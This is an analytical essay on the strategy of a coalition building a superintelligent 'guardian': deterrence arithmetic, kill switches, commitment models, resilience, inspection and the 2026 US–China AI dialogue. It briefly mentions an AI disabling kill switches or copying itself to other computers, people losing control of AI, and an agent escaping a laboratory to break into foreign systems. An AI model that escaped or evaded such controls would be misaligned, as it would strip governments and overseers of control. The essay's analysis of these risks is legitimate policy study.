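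A nuclear threat can work even if the coalition thinks it is probably a bluff. Let *G* be what the coalition gains from completing the guardian, *L* what it would lose in a nuclear war, and *p* the chance that Russia means what it says. The coalition should go ahead only if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*,

which means when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If nuclear war would be nineteen times as bad as the guardian would be good, a 5% chance that Russia is serious is enough to stop the project.

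A Russian threat could work without convincing anyone that an attack was certain, and Russia might obtain a promise about its deterrent or a say in the project in return for withdrawing the threat. But Russian officials have hinted at nuclear war many times since 2022, and Western governments have kept arming Ukraine. Each empty warning lowers *p*. To raise it again, Russia might have to do something dangerous, such as putting its forces on alert, and a mistake could then start an unintended war.

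Its main alternative is to side with China. It could offer energy and the protection of its nuclear forces in exchange for access to Chinese AI. But as the junior partner, it would have to hope that Beijing honored the deal.

### Middle powers

The middle powers could lose a great deal and have few ways to prevent that loss by force. Their governments are only beginning to consider the problem. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a Canadian think tank's workshop, concluded that they must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years.

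Amadori and co-authors have modelled how rapid AI progress would affect world politics if countries did not agree to prevent dangerous AI. They assume that access to the best AI decides almost everything, because the leader's advantage keeps growing once AI does most AI research. In their model, the race ends when one superpower gains a decisive advantage, people lose control of AI, or the state that is behind attacks and starts a major war. An attack is likely if progress is predictable or easy for rivals to see, since the state that is behind can then tell that its position will keep getting worse.

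The third outcome fits Powell's theory of sudden shifts in power. But the whole model rests on a strong assumption, and Stokes's doubts about turning AGI into power apply directly to it. If those doubts are justified, the leader's advantage may grow much faster in the laboratory than outside it. Amadori and co-authors acknowledge that outcomes would be much harder to predict if progress levelled off before AI could automate its own research.

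Middle powers do badly in the model. They can't win the race, and no single one of them can make a superpower stop. They can ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager" in the model. For the wager to succeed, the patron must get to superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war. If the chance of the first is 0.5 and the chance of each of the others is 0.8, the probability of all three is 0.32. The ally would still have no protection against its patron. If the chance of the patron treating it well were only even, the wager would succeed about one time in six. These numbers are invented, but most plausible ones give a poor result because all four conditions have to be met.

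Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, is more hopeful about countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It argues that the United States needs them to beat China, so they can demand access to the best AI in return for their help. They could host American data centres, invest in American AI companies and support American foreign policy. If Washington still refused, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought recognises that this is far outside what their governments would consider today.

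The threat to withhold chips also weakens over time, because a project near completion already has most of the chips it needs. Middle powers would need to bargain early, when their citizens might see no reason to quarrel with their main ally.

Forethought therefore suggests agreed kill switches on American data centres as a stronger guarantee for later. The middle powers would keep supplying chips, and the United States would keep giving them access to its best AI. If the United States cut off that access, the middle powers could destroy the data centres. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, another research group, and mentions a variant in which the data centres are somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

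Such switches would address the commitment problem, because the United States would be giving its allies a way to punish it after it had become much stronger. They would also make an attack a penalty that both sides had accepted in advance, so people would be less likely to mistake it for the start of a war.

But the switches would create some danger themselves. Suppose five allies each hold a switch, and each switch has an independent 2% chance per year of going off through error, hacking or a reckless government. The chance that at least one goes off in a given year is nearly 10%. If three of the five allies had to act together, the chance would fall below 0.01%, but the United States could then defeat the arrangement by winning over any three of them. The switches would also have to work against an AI that might be able to disable them or move itself to computers without them.

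Britain and France are also protected by their own nuclear weapons. Forethought advises middle powers whose forces could survive an attack to keep them for bargaining, not for use. Britain's position is weaker than it looks because it draws its missiles from a stock shared with the United States, while France builds its own.

If all this failed, Forethought suggests that the middle powers ask the United States to slow down and to build a superintelligence that would refuse to help crush other countries. The United States could still grow far richer than everyone else, but it could not use the AI to conquer them. For the promise to bind, American leaders would have to be unable to retrain, replace or bomb the AI, which would mean permanently giving it much of their own power. Outsiders could not confirm this by inspecting the software. Forethought compares the task to working out "who would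 win this civil war" if the American government turned against its own AI.

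## Proposals to remove the motive for attack

A superintelligence that refused to help subjugate other countries would remove much of their reason to attack it, but nobody yet knows how to build one that outsiders could trust. Some less demanding proposals would reassure an excluded state that it will survive the coalition's success, which lowers *d*, the chance of subjugation in the earlier formula. Others would make an attack likely to fail, which lowers *s*. Neither kind has to remove all of the state's fears, because the state will hold back once attacking looks worse than waiting.

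### A promise made before the power to break it

Patell and Guest model a promise of restraint as a game between a leading state and a rival. The leader is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but the rival knows only the odds. The moves come in this order:

1. The leader sends a signal of restraint, which may cost it something.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game and costs each side *c*.
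3. If the rival has not attacked, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

The rival has to choose before the leader does, so it can't wait to see whether the promise was sincere.

Suppose each side would lose 40 in a war. If an aggressive leader used its advantage, it would gain 80 and the rival would lose 100. A restrained leader would gain nothing by using its advantage. Without a signal, the rival attacks if it thinks the leader is more than 40% likely to be aggressive.

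A large sacrifice, such as a huge gift of foreign aid, would not show that a leader is restrained. To avoid being attacked, an aggressive leader would give up as much as 120, the 40 it would lose in a war plus the 80 it hopes to gain later. A restrained leader would give up only as much as 40. Any sacrifice too large for an aggressive leader would therefore also be too large for a restrained one, and both would make a sacrifice smaller than 40.

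A penalty for breaking the promise works better, because the leader incurs it only by using its advantage. If the penalty is at least 80, even an aggressive leader does best by keeping the promise, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces.

The penalty must still hurt the leader after the leader has become much stronger. Patell and Guest call this difficulty the power-shift problem. If AI made the leader's economy ten times larger, a deposit it values at 80 today might matter to it about as much as 8 does now.

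They call the other difficulty the type-shift problem: a restrained government may become aggressive, or an aggressive one may replace it. In their model, the rival attacks if the chance of this exceeds *c* divided by the rival's loss from being dominated, or 0.4 in the example. At 5% a year, the chance reaches 23% after five years and 40% after ten. A rival that expected to catch up within five years could accept the risk, but one facing a permanent guardian could not. A large enough penalty would restrain the new government too, unless it wanted domination even more than the example assumes.

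Doubt about whether the advantage will arrive makes the rival much easier to reassure. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the leader is aggressive. If it is certain that the advantage will arrive, its expected loss from waiting is 70, and it attacks. If it sees only an even chance, the expected loss is 35, and it holds back without any promise. Announcing a guardian would remove much of that doubt.

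### What could serve as a penalty

Patell and Guest suggest modest near-term measures for the United States. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AIs should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, and the Pentagon could stop hiding its most secret AI weapons programmes from most of Congress.

A foreign government would probably discount these measures. The Trump administration maintained that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025. A past war powers bill defined a significant conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and an AI-assisted first strike might meet neither condition. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for AI weapons could persuade rivals that such weapons were coming.

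To stop other countries from building superintelligence, a guardian might also have to shut down data centres on their soil, which it could not do while fully respecting their sovereignty. If its instructions made an exception for rival AI projects, excluded states would want to know who decided what counted as a rival project.

More speculatively, the leader could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips would stay there permanently, so the leader could not wait to get them back before attacking. To avoid losing them, it would have to overpower its victim and the host at the same time. The host could even be an excluded state, though that state might try to copy whatever ran on the chips.

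Another idea is a penalty that takes effect automatically, such as a switch that cuts power to the leader's military data centres if the leader launches a first strike. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the automatic penalty still depended on governments to enforce it. An electronic switch would not need governments to enforce it, but a rival could trigger it by faking evidence of an attack, which would disarm the leader.

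The leader could also build weapons that stay locked until sensors detect an attack. These weapons would have to make up most of its arsenal, since otherwise it could attack with the rest. The leader would have reason to fool the sensors into unlocking its weapons, and the rival would have reason to fool them into keeping the weapons locked while it attacked.

None of these devices exists for AI, and no government has offered to build one. They might still help a coalition whose rivals were only just frightened enough to attack. Even Patell and Guest doubt that anything now available would stop rivals from attacking if they were sure that the coalition was hostile and would succeed.

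### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Michael Mazarr's proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, depends less on trust. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also learn as much as it could about AI projects in China and elsewhere, and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and its society hard to cripple, by dispersing, hiding and defending data centres and keeping the means to retaliate.

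The promise not to attack would be the weakest part, as Mazarr recognises. A state will find it easy to keep if it sees no need to attack, but will break it if it expects to be subjugated. The promise could still calm a builder that was rushing because it feared sabotage.

But a coalition building a guardian could not honestly make this promise, because the guardian's task includes stopping rivals' AI progress. Resilient Equilibrium is therefore an alternative to a guardian. It would protect a state left out of a project by preventing any project from getting far enough ahead to be decisive. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, states may be able to keep level with each other. But if one project suddenly pulls ahead, the third part of the plan fails, and the states behind have the same reasons to attack as before.

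Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also relies on resilience. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and then responding, instead of firing on warning. Their strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare the country to counter whatever military uses of AI its enemies developed. It aims to help the United States avoid disaster whichever way the AI race goes, rather than to win the race, and it takes no position on how fast AI should advance.

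Rideout lowers *s* for anyone thinking of attacking the United States when it is ahead, because its industry is sturdier. When the United States is behind, better defences lower *d*, so it has less need to attack the leader. An excluded state that could build similar defences would become less dangerous to its neighbours. A coalition might even want to help, for example by leaving the state's submarines alone and selling it better cyberdefences. But few states could afford defences against a superintelligence, and a guardian might treat some of those defences as a threat to its work.

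### Whether protection looks like aggression

Supporters of deterrence by sabotage see a danger in this hardening. Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to leave their AI projects exposed, because a state that buries its data centres may be preparing to bid for sole control of superintelligence. But a state with no such plan would also bury its data centres if it were worried about terrorists.

This objection can be tested with the earlier formula, in which an attack is worthwhile when *s* × *d* × *V* exceeds *r* × *W*. If hardening halves *s*, a rival's estimate of *d* would have to double, say from 0.3 to 0.6, to make attacking as attractive as before. If the rival already put *d* above 0.5, added suspicion could not cancel the effect, because *d* cannot exceed 1. Effective hardening should therefore discourage the most frightened states, which are the ones most likely to attack. Hardening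 is more likely to backfire with states that had barely worried before, or if it is conspicuous but does little to protect the project.

The objection is stronger during construction, because a rival may attack before the tunnels are finished, as Israel attacked reactors before they started up. Hardening is safest early, when *d* is low and nobody is close to superintelligence. Dispersing computers and backing up models would attract less attention than moving the computers inside a mountain.

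### The agreement between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have shown that enemies can promise not to attack each other's most sensitive sites and keep the promise for decades. On 31 December 1988 their prime ministers, Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, signed an agreement not to destroy or damage each other's nuclear installations, or help anyone else do so. It covers reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. Its wording is broad enough to rule out sabotage as well as bombing.

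India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites, with coordinates, every 1 January since 1992, even when they were barely speaking. Neither side has inspectors to check the lists, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first one.

The agreement has stayed in force through the Kargil war of 1999, a long military standoff in 2001 and 2002, air raids in 2019 and four days of heavier fighting in May 2025. In the 2025 fighting, India struck air bases across Pakistan, including one near hills where Pakistan is rumoured to store nuclear weapons. India denied hitting the hills, and the IAEA found no release of radiation from any Pakistani nuclear site. The two governments exchanged their lists as usual the following January.

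It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the agreement caused. Bombing a reactor could spread fallout over the attacker's own people, and Pakistan had reportedly warned in the 1980s that it would hit Indian reactors in return. By the time the agreement came into force in 1991, both countries could build nuclear weapons, so a preventive attack would have come too late.

Better evidence comes from December 1985, when Pakistan was still working towards a bomb and Gandhi orally promised its ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, not to attack. India kept its word and let Pakistan finish. But India had already tested a nuclear device in 1974, so a Pakistani bomb would at worst make the two countries equals. Nobody has shown that such a promise would hold if the finished project would leave one side at the other's mercy.

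A similar agreement on AI would require little of the states that signed it. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so a list of coordinates would reveal little. The agreement could keep a state from bombing a data centre during some other war, or from mistaking an accident for sabotage. It would do much less to restrain a state convinced that a guardian would end its independence.

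### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in May, September and November. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

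The American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, makes them sound more ambitious than they are. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The Chinese statement called the talks a dialogue on AI.

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week after Bessent spoke,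 neither government had explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said the next day they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those curbs among the main threats to the truce between the two countries.

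As far as is publicly known, these agreements do not limit what either country may build, provide for inspections or forbid sabotage. They hardly change the reasons for attacking a decisive project, but they could make a mistaken attack less likely. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into American computers, a prompt warning from Beijing might keep Washington from treating it as an act of war. The same channel would be less useful for denying that a secret project existed, because a government would send the same denial whether or not it had one.

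### Whether inspectors could show that nothing is happening

An excluded state would be more reassured if inspectors could confirm that its rival was not carrying out a forbidden training run. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963, when negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it feared, not a scientific calculation. The two countries settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

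Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. Companies would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask to visit when something looked wrong. Chips might eventually use cryptography to prove how their owners had used them without revealing details of the training.

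Such a system could make it hard to hide a run in declared data centres. Spreading the run across many sites would protect it from bombs but make inspectors more likely to find it. Suppose inspectors check a random tenth of a country's data centres each month and always recognise a forbidden run when they see part of it. If the run uses one ordinary site, they have a 90% chance of missing it in a given month. If it uses twenty, that chance falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they recognise the run at only half the sites where they could see it, the chance of missing it across twenty sites rises to about 36%.

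Even imperfect inspectors could reassure a worried state. An inspection system might detect 90% of forbidden runs in a year and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. A rival that began the year thinking there was a 50% chance the other side was cheating, and heard no alarm, should lower its estimate to 10%. In the earlier example, that is just low enough for sabotage to stop being worthwhile, if cheating would certainly lead to subjugation.

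Undeclared chips are the largest gap. Patell and Guest point out that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking much of a country's computing power. The limit on computation would also need to be lowered regularly. If better methods keep halving the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, after two years a developer could reach the forbidden level with an eighth of the computation, without having to declare the run.

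Inspection also carries risks for the state being inspected. Daley draws on the work of Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows whether a state is complying also exposes its weaknesses to attack. Logs detailed enough to rule out a forbidden training run might reveal how a laboratory trains its models or which sites matter most. Using AI to analyse the logs would catch more cheating, but it would also let each side learn more of the other's secrets. A state that feared a strike might refuse to share logs that would help a rival choose targets.

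States are most likely to accept this exchange when neither expects a small lead to last. Daley notes that a leader expecting a lasting monopoly would have no reason to warn its rivals. A coalition about to finish a guardian would be in roughly that position, so it would have to agree to inspection years earlier, while still unsure of winning.

Once the coalition was openly building a guardian, its rivals would want proof that the guardian would leave them alone, instead of proof that no forbidden run was taking place. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult to provide. Inspectors would have to establish what the model would do in situations that had never arisen, and make sure that nobody altered it afterwards. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to do things it used to refuse.
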